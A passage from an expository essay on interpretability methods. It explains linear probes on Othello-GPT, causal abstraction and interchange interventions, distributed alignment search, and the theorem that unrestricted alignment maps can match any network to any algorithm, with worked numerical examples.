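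Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, reached a different conclusion by relabelling each disc as the current player's or the opponent's. This raised the accuracy of linear probes from about 75% to 99.6%.

A little algebra shows how this can happen. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 when the current player is black and −1 when the current player is white. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is then

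c = m × p

Suppose the network stores m and p along separate directions. A linear probe can read either, but it can't read their product. To do that, it would need a score um + vp + b that is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The disc is black when m = p = 1 or m = p = −1, and the scores for those two cases add up to 2b. The scores for the two white cases also add up to 2b, so b would have to be both positive and negative.

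On turns when black is to move, "black" and "own" pick out the same discs, so the same linear probe works for both labels. Whether the board appeared to be linearly represented across turns therefore depended on whether the researchers labelled discs by colour or as "own" and "opponent's". The network's structure gives some reason to prefer "own" and "opponent's". Nanda and colleagues found that some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, attend only to one player's moves.

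### Does the Othello network have a world model?

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as a representation or mapping of a world, ideally a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves structure. It takes the Othello results to support the idea that language models can function as world models. Hoare's condition for a correct data representation also requires that structure be preserved. For Othello, this means that reading the board from the activations after a move should give the same result as reading it from the activations before the move and then applying the rules.

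Finding information inside a network is weak evidence that the network represents it if researchers check only ordinary games. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a hypothetical network that doesn't represent the board but lets a probe recover the list of moves. If the probe had learned the rules, it could work out the board from those moves. Its readings would always be correct, so they would satisfy Hoare's equation, and the network's legal moves would always fit them. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies the same general weakness in probing, which relies on the presence of information, although a claim about representation also requires that the network use it.

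The stronger evidence comes from editing the network's activations. Li and colleagues adjusted them until their probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then checked whether the network's predicted moves were legal on the new board. Nanda and colleagues repeated the test with a simpler edit, adding the direction for "own" or "opponent's" to the activations. Across 1,000 positions, they counted the illegal moves the network predicted and the legal moves it missed.

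| Edit | Average errors after changing a disc's owner |
|---|---|
| None | 2.72 |
| Adjustment with the nonlinear probe | 0.12 |
| Addition of a linear direction | 0.10 |

The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could reach. We would not expect a network that relied only on the list of moves to choose moves that fit such a board. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the network uses the board.

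Editing the network's representation of the board can change its predicted moves, but this does not show that every prediction depends on the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often settled on the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where their probes could read the complete board. Simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when most of the board is full, though editing the board representation still changed the predicted moves at that stage, with an average of 0.11 errors. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several ways of finding legal moves, only some of which use the full board.

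### The most prominent activity may not matter most

The Othello researchers knew which property to look for. Without that knowledge, a researcher who starts with the strongest patterns in the activations can be misled. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a network trained to report two features of its input, which it learned to do perfectly. One feature was easy because a weighted sum could detect it, while the other required a complicated nonlinear calculation.

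In the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variation in activity and the hard one for about 5%. The task required both equally, and the last step of the computation was the same for each. Yet principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, showed only the easy feature clearly. Researchers also compared networks by checking which inputs produced similar activations in each. By this measure, a network that computed both features was much like one that computed only the easy feature and very different from one that computed only the hard feature.

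This is partly because networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned early take up more of the activity. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Another reason is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, which can spread the feature's signal over many directions.

Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, is a more extreme case. A toy version for sums below 100 keeps only the last two digits of every result. Alice hides 3 and 4 by adding the secret numbers 58 and 71, which gives 61 and 75. A computer that doesn't know the secret numbers adds 61 and 75 to get 36. Alice adds her secret numbers to get 29, subtracts that from 36, and gets 7. The computer has added her numbers correctly, although nothing in its memory looks like 3, 4 or 7. Fully homomorphic encryption can do this for any calculation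 made up of additions and multiplications, and decrypting each step gives the corresponding step of the original calculation.

So a simple probe can fail to find information that the system is using in its computation. Lampinen and colleagues note that such encryption is too slow for many practical uses, which may be a clue to why brains and trained networks tend to represent information in simpler formats.

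Interventions can still miss features, because researchers usually choose what to edit with the same tools that favour prominent patterns. A strong edit to one feature can also overwhelm the effects of others, making that feature look like the only cause of the behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible and checking which parts the known features don't explain. In their example, editing the easy feature would leave the network's answers about the hard one unexplained, so a researcher would know to keep looking.

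## How is a claim that a network runs an algorithm tested?

Editing a disc in Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board showed that the network uses that representation. The claim that a network runs a particular algorithm is stronger, because it covers all of the algorithm's variables and how they affect each other. Researchers test it by changing the network's internal state, making the matching change in the algorithm, and checking whether both still produce the same output.

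Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain how such a claim is tested by using a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the two pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" for two diamonds and two smiling faces, because the objects match in each pair. It is also "yes" for a diamond with a square and a smile with a frown, because neither pair matches. If only one pair matches, the answer is "no". Chimpanzees and two-year-olds can do this if they have explicit symbols to help them, but pigeons have not succeeded.

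### Causal models and causal abstraction

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for each one, which gives its value from the values of other variables. The obvious algorithm for the pair task is a circuit of three gates. A₁ and A₂ are the objects in the first pair, A₃ and A₄ are those in the second, and each is 0 or 1. An XNOR gate gives 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ:

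B₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂)

B₂ = XNOR(A₃, A₄)

C = XNOR(B₁, B₂)

A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are its activations, and its weights determine the rules.

An intervention replaces a variable's rule, in the simplest case with a fixed value. Setting B₂ to 1 stops it from depending on A₃ and A₄, but C still depends on B₂.

To compare a network L with an algorithm H, a researcher needs a mapping τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and a rule ω that matches each intervention on the network with one on the algorithm. Let I be a stated set of interventions on the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, relative to I, if for every intervention i in I

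τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here Run gives the values of all the variables after the computation finishes. The left side is the result of intervening on the network, letting it run, and translating the outcome. The right side is the result of translating the intervention, making it on the algorithm, and letting that run. The two results must be the same. This is Hoare's condition for a correct data representation, extended from the operations a program performs to the changes an experimenter makes.

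How much the equation requires depends on the set I. If I contains only changes of input, the values of B₁ and B₂ must be readable from the network's state for every input, which is all that a perfect probe would show. The display-only adding machine would pass this test, but it fails once I includes changes to the stored sum.

Most experiments use interchange interventions. The researcher runs the network on a base input, but replaces part of its internal state with the value that part has on a source input. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, illustrates this with addition. The base is 17 + 25, where the ones add up to 12 and the algorithm carries a 1. The source is 30 + 47, where it carries nothing. If the algorithm uses the carry from the source when adding the base, it answers 32 instead of 42. A language model that runs this algorithm should do the same when the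 researcher replaces the part of its state that holds the carry with its value from the source. Since 32 is the wrong answer to both sums, the model is unlikely to produce it by accident.

### One intervention in numbers

Geiger, Harding and Icard built a small network by hand that has the three-gate circuit as a causal abstraction. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

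h₁ = ReLU(xW₁),  h₂ = ReLU(h₁W₂),  y = ReLU(h₂W₃)

ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves others unchanged. The weights are:

```
W₁ =  1  -1   0   0     W₂ =  1  -1   1   0     W₃ =   1
     -1   1   0   0           1  -1   1   0            1
      0   0   1  -1          -1   1   0   1          -0.99
      0   0  -1   1          -1   1   0   1          -0.99
```

(The published version omits the minus signs in W₃, which would make the network wrong whenever both pairs differ. A formula for a larger version of the network includes them.)

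If p is the difference between the first two inputs, ignoring its sign, and q is the difference between the last two, the whole network computes

y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

With inputs of 0 and 1, y is 0.01 if exactly one pair differs, and 0 otherwise. If the weights were −1 instead of −0.99, y would always be 0.

The mapping sets B₁ to 1 if the first two numbers in h₁ are equal, B₂ to 1 if the last two are equal, and C to 1 if y is 0. Nothing in the circuit corresponds to the second hidden layer, so the mapping leaves it out. The table shows a base input, a source input, and the result of copying the first two numbers of h₁ from the source into the base.

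| | h₁ | h₂ | y | B₁, B₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Source: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Base with B₁ from the source | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |

In the circuit, copying B₁ makes both relations "different", so C becomes 1. The network's y becomes 0, which encodes the same answer. Neither the base nor the source input gives this answer without the copying. The 16 possible inputs give 256 combinations of base and source. The network agrees with the circuit on all of them, whether the researcher copies B₁ or B₂.

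The circuit and the network can disagree if an experimenter sets hidden units to arbitrary values. Suppose both pairs match, and the experimenter sets the first two hidden units to 5. The two units are equal, so the rule gives B₁ = 1, and the circuit answers 1. But the network now has p = 10, so y = 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and it answers 0. For interchange experiments, *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines the mapping only for internal values that some input produces. This excludes the 5s, but then the claim makes no prediction about such states.

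### Why single neurons rarely match variables

Nothing in training keeps each variable in its own group of neurons, so the directions that encode different variables often share neurons.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a very small example. A network has to say whether two statements are both true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The natural algorithm stores each statement's truth value in its own variable and then combines them. But the network's two hidden neurons hold the inputs after a rotation of 20 degrees:

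h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

Here h₁ and h₂ are single neurons. The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above 0, which is correct for all four inputs. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Copying the algorithm's first variable from the source makes both variables true, so the network should output "true".

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 | Answer |
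|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| Source (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |
| Copy the first neuron | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | False |
| Copy the first rotated coordinate | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

Copying the first neuron fails because its value depends on both statements. In the last row, the researcher first rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, which gives the base coordinates (0, 1) and the source coordinates (1, 1). Copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives (1, 1), and rotating forward again gives the neurons' new values. The rotation preserves all the information and describes the same point along axes that give each variable its own coordinate.

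For this reason, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat the choice of units as part of the hypothesis. An experiment can refute a proposed set of axes, just as it can refute a proposed algorithm.

### How distributed alignment search finds the rotation

Nobody can guess the right rotation in a network with thousands of activations, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, which learns the rotation from examples. The researcher picks a layer and decides how many rotated coordinates to assign to each variable. Each training example consists of a base input, one or more source inputs, and the answer that the algorithm gives after the interchange. The program rotates the activations, copies the chosen coordinates from the source activations into the base activations, reverses the rotation, and runs the rest of the network. If the network's answer differs from the algorithm's,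 the program adjusts the rotation slightly to bring the two answers closer, leaving the network's weights unchanged.

The result is an interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. On the pair task, a researcher can get an accuracy of 50% even by copying a part of the network that affects nothing. With balanced inputs, the base and source agree about a relation half the time, and in those cases the algorithm predicts no change.

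Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the pair task, with random vectors as objects, until it made no mistakes. They compared three algorithms that also solve the task perfectly. The first computes both relations and compares them. The second computes only the first pair's relation as a separate step. The third stores only the first object and does everything else in the final step. The table gives the highest accuracy each algorithm reached in any layer.

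| Variables in the algorithm | Learned rotation | Search over groups of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Relations of both pairs | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Relation of the first pair | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.55 | 0.54 |

No test of outputs could distinguish these algorithms, but the interventions are strong evidence against the one that stores the first object. That algorithm's low accuracy also shows that the search can't make every algorithm fit when the mapping must be a rotation. The two relations appear in the first layer but are nearly impossible to find in the third, presumably because the network has combined them by then.

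One reservation about the high scores is that Geiger, Wu and colleagues measured them on the same examples from which the search learned the rotation, and reported the best of three runs. The other comes from their test of the search on networks with random weights, which get the pair task right only half the time. They take this test as a check that the method can't create new behaviour out of random structure. The search couldn't raise accuracy above chance in small random networks, but accuracy did rise when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because the search had more random structure to choose from. The test is reassuring about small networks, but in very large ones some of a high score could come from the search.

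### What the accuracy score leaves untested

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses distributed alignment search on language models and takes high accuracy to mean that the model faithfully implements the proposed algorithm. This conclusion is too strong, since high accuracy is compatible with several other explanations.

One is that the copied state contains something more basic than the variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found this in a version of BERT that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car". Their algorithm had one variable for whether the first sentence's key word implies the second's, as "taxi" implies "car", and another for whether the sentences contained a negation. The accuracy was 100%. But they could split the part of the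 state they had matched to the word relation almost perfectly into one part for each word. The network was storing the two words there, not their relation. Copying the words also copies the relation, because it can be worked out from them. In the pair task, the same check failed to find the first object, with an accuracy of about 50%, so that network does seem to store the relation itself.

The score also depends only on the final answer. *PLOT* (2026) points out that this kind of intervention specifies which parts of a network to change, but not which of its states stand for which values. If the copied part is close to the output, the test may be too easy. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests GPT-2 on choosing the right name to complete a sentence. In the proposed algorithm, some attention heads inhibit the wrong name, and "name-mover" heads then copy the other name to the output. The paper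 compares a circuit made more concentrated by extra training, a circuit from a frozen model, and the unmodified model.

| Copied part | Concentrated circuit | Frozen circuit | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-mover heads | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.995 |
| Inhibition heads | 0.930 | 0.735 | 0.645 |

Copying the output of the name-mover heads is close to copying the answer, so almost any algorithm for the task would predict the same result. Copying the earlier variable is a much better test of this particular algorithm.

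A score also applies only to the inputs that the researcher tried. The definition in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama adds, requires the network and the algorithm to agree on every pair in a stated dataset, so they can meet it and still disagree on other inputs.

Finally, the intervention can make the network do something it never normally does. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how combining two directions can produce this effect. Suppose activations along direction u are −1 for one value of a property and +1 for the other, but later layers don't respond to u. They do respond to direction v, but activations along v are 0 on all ordinary inputs. In (u, v) coordinates, the base is then (−1, 0) and the source is (1, 0). If a search chooses the diagonal between u and v as its coordinate, copying that coordinate from the source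 adds (1, 1) to the base and gives (0, 1). The activation along v is now 1, and the answer changes as the algorithm predicted, but through a pathway that is inactive in normal use.

This can also happen outside contrived cases. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often push activations into states the network wouldn't normally reach. Some of these shifts are harmless because later layers ignore them, but others activate hidden pathways. Grant and colleagues adapted a training method to keep edited activations closer to normal ones, which makes harmful shifts less likely but doesn't rule them out.

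One warning sign is that changing part of a network's state has more effect than replacing the whole state. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) re-examines results from CausalGym, a benchmark that measures how far an intervention shifts a model's preference between two answers. Intervening on directions learned by distributed alignment search typically had two to three times the effect of copying the entire state at the same place. On ten tasks where an error in the benchmark's code made no difference, the learned directions had a larger effect than the whole state in all 90 comparisons, whereas other methods did so in 76 of 600. The paper concludes that the search partly creates the effect it reports, because its objective favours larger effects. Accuracy can't go above 100%, so an accuracy score could hide such an excess.

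### A variable that exists only after re-description

Even with perfect agreement on every input, people can disagree about whether a variable is in the system. Geiger, Harding and Icard show this with a second circuit for the pair task:

D₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂)

D₂ = XNOR(XNOR(A₁, A₂), XNOR(A₃, A₄))

C = D₂

D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and C repeats it. D₁ holds the relation of the first pair, but it has no effect on C, like the sum in the display-only machine. Neither variable holds the relation of the second pair, which is B₂ in the three-gate circuit. But B₂ can be calculated from them:

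B₂ = XNOR(D₁, D₂)

Re-describing (D₁, D₂) as (D₁, XNOR(D₁, D₂)) loses no information, because doing it twice restores the original values. Under this re-description, the second circuit has exactly the same variables and rules as the first.

The table uses the same base and source as before. If the three-gate circuit takes B₂ from the source, both relations are "same" and the answer is 1.

| | D₁ | D₂ | C |
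|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Source: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy D₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy D₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Re-describe, copy B₂, and convert back | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No copying of D₁ and D₂ as they stand gives the predicted answer, but copying B₂ after the re-description does.

Holding B₂ at a fixed value for every input takes more than fixing a value in the circuit. B₂ is 1 when D₂ equals D₁, and D₁ changes with the input. The experimenter therefore has to replace the function that computes D₂. To set B₂ to 1, D₂ becomes XNOR(A₁, A₂), and to set it to 0, D₂ becomes the opposite, XOR(A₁, A₂), which is 1 when the two inputs differ. Setting B₁ also requires a new function. For B₁ = 0, D₁ becomes 0 and D₂ becomes XOR(A₃, A₄). (The paper's own illustration shows the replacement for B₁ = 1 by mistake.)

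Whether the second circuit contains B₂ depends on which mappings are allowed:

- **Only the circuit's own variables:** it doesn't, as the failed copies show.
- **Rotations of D₁ and D₂:** it still doesn't. If the values are written as +1 and −1, B₂ is the product D₁ × D₂. Copying a rotated coordinate can only change D₂ to a weighted sum of old values, which can't reproduce a product in every case, as with the colour of Othello discs.
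- **Any re-description that loses nothing:** it does, and the match with the three-gate circuit is perfect.

The case against B₂ is that no part of the second circuit responds to the second pair alone. The mapping computes an XNOR of D₁ and D₂, which no gate in the circuit does, and the experimenter has to rewire the circuit to hold B₂ fixed. In the three-gate circuit, B₂ is a gate's output and meets Harding's three conditions for a representation.

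Geiger, Harding and Icard nevertheless think the match is meaningful, because someone who makes these replacements can control the second circuit exactly as if B₁ and B₂ were inside it, and can change one without disturbing the other. They accept this as a minimal sense of running an algorithm, though they acknowledge a strong intuition that the second circuit doesn't really run the first one's algorithm. They argue that if B₂ has a vehicle there, it must be something more abstract than a set of the circuit's states, and they describe it in terms of the operations that set the variable.

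Both sides agree on what every gate does and how every intervention turns out, so another experiment on the circuit wouldn't settle their disagreement. "This circuit contains B₂" is a definite claim only once someone has said which mappings count. A ban on all re-description would also rule out the trained network's perfect score, which depended on a rotation. But some limit is needed if the aim is to learn which algorithm a network runs, because Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if every mapping is allowed.

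## Can every network be matched to every algorithm?

Distributed alignment search looks for a rotation that matches parts of a network's activations to an algorithm's variables. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation, so Sutter and colleagues asked what happens when the alignment map can be any invertible function. They proved that, under five assumptions, a perfect map exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task. With that map, the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts after every interchange intervention.

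The theorem matches an adding network to front-to-back addition, back-to-front addition and any other way of reaching the same sum. It doesn't match the network to an algorithm that multiplies, because that algorithm gives different answers.

### The five assumptions

The possible inputs must be countable, meaning one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. Texts meet this condition because each is a finite string of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Digital images of a given size also meet it.

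The theorem requires that no layer lose information about the input, so different inputs must produce different activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets this requirement if its activations are exact real numbers. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) goes beyond random weights. It acknowledges that single components of a transformer can merge different vectors, but its result concerns only the vectors that actual prompts produce. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2 meets all the conditions of that proof. The theorem doesn't cover networks that lose information, such as the hand-built network for the pair task, which gives the same activations whether the first pair is 0, 0 or 1, 1.

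Every answer must be reachable from every layer, meaning that some activations at that layer make the network give it a higher score than every other answer. A language model could fail this condition if some token in its large vocabulary can never get the highest score, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

The network must also be large enough for the algorithm. Each variable needs its own coordinate, in a later layer than the variables it depends on, and every layer needs at least one coordinate that isn't assigned to a variable.

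Finally, the network must solve the task. An alignment map re-describes the activations and then converts them back, so it changes nothing when nobody intervenes. If the network gets an ordinary input wrong, no map can correct the error.

### How an unrestricted map produces the match

A small example shows the main idea of the proof. Suppose a network solves the pair task for inputs of four binary digits, and one of its layers has two activations and loses no information. The 16 possible inputs can be numbered from 0 to 15 by reading each as a binary number. The map assigns input n the coordinates (n, n). Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so the first can stand for any variable that an algorithm computes from the input.

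If the base is 0, 0, 1, 0 and the source is 1, 1, 0, 0, their numbers are 2 and 12. Copying the first coordinate from the source into the base gives (12, 2). No ordinary input has these coordinates, so whoever builds the map can choose which activations they stand for. The builder works out what the algorithm would output and picks activations that make the rest of the network produce the same output.

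| | Coordinates | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base: 0, 0, 1, 0 | (2, 2) | 0 |
| Source: 1, 1, 0, 0 | (12, 12) | 1 |
| Copy, with a map built for "relation of the first pair" | (12, 2) | 0 |
| Copy, with a map built for "identity of the first object" | (12, 2) | 1 |

An algorithm that stores the relation of the first pair takes "same" from the source. The base's second pair is still "different", so the answer is 0. An algorithm that stores the first object takes a 1 from the source, which turns the input into 1, 0, 1, 0. The objects in each pair now differ, so the answer is 1. The same network fits both algorithms perfectly. The two maps treat the 16 ordinary inputs identically and differ only in where they send the 240 mixed coordinates, such as (12, 2). Each map contains a table of answers for these coordinates, which its builder worked out in advance.

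The method also works when there are infinitely many inputs. A slight change to the activations doesn't change a clear answer, so each answer has a region of activations that produce it. Each region contains uncountably many points, while the mixed coordinates are countable, so the builder can give each mixture its own point and keep the map invertible. The full proof goes through the network layer by layer and treats the states that interventions leave in one layer as additional starting states for the next.

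Each coordinate in the example resembles the tape recorder that Chalmers added to a machine that prints zero, since it records the entire input and the mapping does the remaining computation. But Chalmers could exclude some false implementations, such as the two clocks, by requiring each part of the program to have its own physical region. An alignment map doesn't have to meet that requirement, because every coordinate can depend on every neuron in the layer. Unlike Putnam's description of the rock, the match therefore holds under interventions on one variable at a time.

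Checking whether the intervention puts the network in an unnatural state, a problem that Grant and colleagues found with common methods, might reveal such a match. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu, 2026) develops such a test. Liu added pathways to pretrained language models, designed so that the pathways stay inactive on every benchmark prompt. When Liu trained distributed alignment search with some of these pathways present, 81–100% of its successes on a gender task came mainly through them. The test keeps later units within the range they show on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer. If the model's preference for that answer then shrinks, the intervention was relying on unusual activity.

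This could expose a map that relies on dormant pathways, but the map in the example doesn't need them. Its builder can place (12, 2) extremely close to the activations of some ordinary input whose answer is 1. The later layers then do almost exactly what they do for that input, so nothing looks unnatural.

### Three kinds of alignment map

The proof shows that a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map and measured their interchange-intervention accuracy on examples they had kept out of training:

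- **Identity:** the neurons stay as they are, and the search only chooses which ones to match to each variable.
- **Linear:** the map is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, as in the original version of distributed alignment search.
- **Nonlinear:** the map is itself a neural network of a reversible type. Each layer splits the activations into two halves, adds a function of one half to the other, and then does the same in the opposite direction. Subtracting the same amounts in reverse order recovers the original activations, however complicated the functions are.

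They first returned to the three-layer network for the pair task. With linear maps, accuracy for the algorithms that compute relations again fell in the third layer. An investigator who used only these maps would have concluded that the relations are available early and then merge. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so this pattern disappeared. The most flexible map still scored over 80% on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task.

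In their most informative experiment, Sutter and colleagues chose the algorithm each network would use. The task involves three pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the second pair matches and at least one of the others does. One algorithm computes "pairs 1 and 2 both match" and "pairs 2 and 3 both match", then checks whether either is true. The other computes "pair 2 matches" and "pair 1 or pair 3 matches", then checks whether both are true. They trained one network to store the first algorithm's intermediate values in its second layer, and another to store the second algorithm's. They then tested each network's second layer for both algorithms.

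| Network trained to use | Algorithm tested | Identity and linear maps | Nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| First algorithm | First | Perfect | Nearly perfect |
| First algorithm | Second | About 0.75 | Nearly perfect |
| Second algorithm | Second | Perfect | Perfect |
| Second algorithm | First | About 0.65 | Perfect |

The simpler maps correctly identified the algorithm in both networks. The nonlinear map made the right and wrong algorithms look equally good.

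### Language models that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of small language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses a single variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then answers with the other person.

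Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learn this task. Yet nonlinear maps matched the algorithm to untrained models of every size with perfect accuracy. After training, the algorithm could still be matched to the models with 31 million and 70 million weights, which never learn the task, but less accurately. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the activations of these small models concentrate in a few directions late in training, which makes it harder for the map to extract the information required for the match.

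A model that can't complete the sentences can still pass a test of how it completes them, because the test only counts answers after an intervention. Combining half of one sentence's coordinates with half of another's generally produces a new state, and the trained map can send that state to activations that yield the right name. Without an intervention, the map has no effect and the model is as bad at the task as before. The theorem doesn't cover these cases because it assumes that the network solves the task, but they show that a network can score highly without meeting that assumption.

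For the model with 410 million weights, an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect at every checkpoint, even though the model only began to learn the task around training step 3,000. Linear maps were nearly perfect only once training had finished.

### The algorithm that stayed near 50%

One result seems to contradict the theorem. For the pair-task algorithm that stores the first object, accuracy stayed around 50% with all three kinds of map. To find out why, Sutter and colleagues ran 1,280,000 random inputs through the network, repeated this with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same activations. The network therefore seemed to preserve the information that the theorem requires.

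They then measured the nonlinear map's accuracy on its own training examples. It got over 99% with 1,000 examples but never above 55% with 1,280,000. They concluded that the map was too small to represent the very complicated function that the proof describes.

The network's geometry made the problem harder. Among the original inputs, the closest pairs with different relations were about twice as far apart as the closest pairs with the same relations. In the third layer, they were about 45 times as far apart. The network kept inputs with the same relations distinct, but placed them so close together that it would be hard for a map to identify the first object in each.

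This is a reasonable explanation, but it also shows the problem with allowing every map. Someone who believes that the network stores the first object can blame the low score on the map and ask for a larger one, and by the theorem, a perfect one exists. When Sutter and colleagues couldn't find a match for one of five further training runs of the 410-million-weight Pythia model, they similarly suspected that they hadn't trained the map well enough. If any invertible map will do, no low score can refute the claim that the network runs the algorithm, so the claim is empirically empty relative to interchange interventions. Only wrong outputs on ordinary inputs could still refute it.

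### Do the maps work on new inputs?

Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, because building it requires complete information about the network and every state an intervention can produce. A map learned from limited data may not work on other inputs.

In the main Pythia experiment, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even complex maps could no longer match the algorithm to the random model with 410 million weights. On the trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well. Apparently, the map for the random model had learned facts about particular names, while the trained model handled different names similarly enough for the map to work on new ones.

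However, testing on new inputs doesn't always separate true matches from false ones. In the experiment with three pairs of objects, Sutter and colleagues also measured accuracy on new random examples, and the wrong algorithm still scored as well as the right one. The test with new names was harder because its inputs differed systematically from the training inputs. These two experiments show that the choice of new inputs matters, but they don't settle how far generalisation can serve as a test of explanation.

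### The non-linear representation dilemma

The obvious response, allowing only linear maps, assumes that networks encode variables linearly, which some don't. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks encode each symbol as the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence as the vector's size, so a search limited to rotations could miss variables that the network uses. Allowing all maps avoids that mistake but makes every algorithm fit. Sutter and colleagues call this trade-off the non-linear representation dilemma.

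One compromise would be to allow some nonlinear maps and penalise complicated ones, but an investigator would then have to decide how much extra complexity to accept for a given gain in accuracy. For example, a rotation might match one algorithm with 90% accuracy, while an eight-layer map matches another with 100%. Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to make this trade-off without an assumption about how networks encode information. They point out that the same problem arose with probes, where researchers proposed several measures of complexity and never settled on one.

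In the Pythia results, the accuracy of linear maps rose and fell roughly with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that this favours linear maps, but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they too may have learned part of it. Choosing the maps is also circular, because researchers would like to use causal abstraction to discover how networks encode variables, but have to assume an answer before they can choose. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, with linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear encoding.

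### Is a perfect match still worth something?

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and treat it as a stronger version of Putnam's and Searle's triviality arguments. They are still inclined to say that such a network runs the algorithm, in the same minimal sense as the second circuit for the pair task.

Geiger, Harding and Icard again base their view on the control that the match gives an experimenter. On a widely held view of causal explanation, explaining something means knowing what would change it and how to control it. They suggest reading the proof as a recipe for such control, though they admit that following it may not always be feasible.

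The paper compares the theorem to results showing that any agent that performs well enough at certain tasks must contain an internal model of its surroundings. People usually welcome those results as discoveries about agents, even though the results also place no limits on the mapping between the agent's states and the model.

The control is real, but in the pair-task example it comes from knowing which activations make the network answer 0 and which make it answer 1. Anyone who knows this can make the network imitate any algorithm by working out the algorithm's answer and setting the activations that produce it. Doing so teaches them nothing about how the network reaches its answers without intervention.

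Geiger, Harding and Icard largely allow for this, because they separate implementing an algorithm from being explained by it. They think the feeling that a network "doesn't really" run an algorithm is about whether the algorithm gives a good explanation. If the aim were only to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs, in one network at one moment, they doubt that anyone could ask for more than a perfect match. But researchers usually want to know what a network will do with new inputs or after more training, and an arbitrary map helps little with that.

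Geiger, Harding and Icard disagree with Sutter and colleagues less than it first appears. Both groups accept that an unrestricted match always exists under the stated assumptions and that it reveals little about how the network works. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the unrestricted definition is vacuous, while Geiger, Harding and Icard keep it as a minimum requirement for explanation and look for further conditions.

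In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) count a variable as faithful only if it reflects how the network actually arrives at its predictions. They argue that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, even when the map is linear.

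## Does allowing only simple mappings solve the problem?

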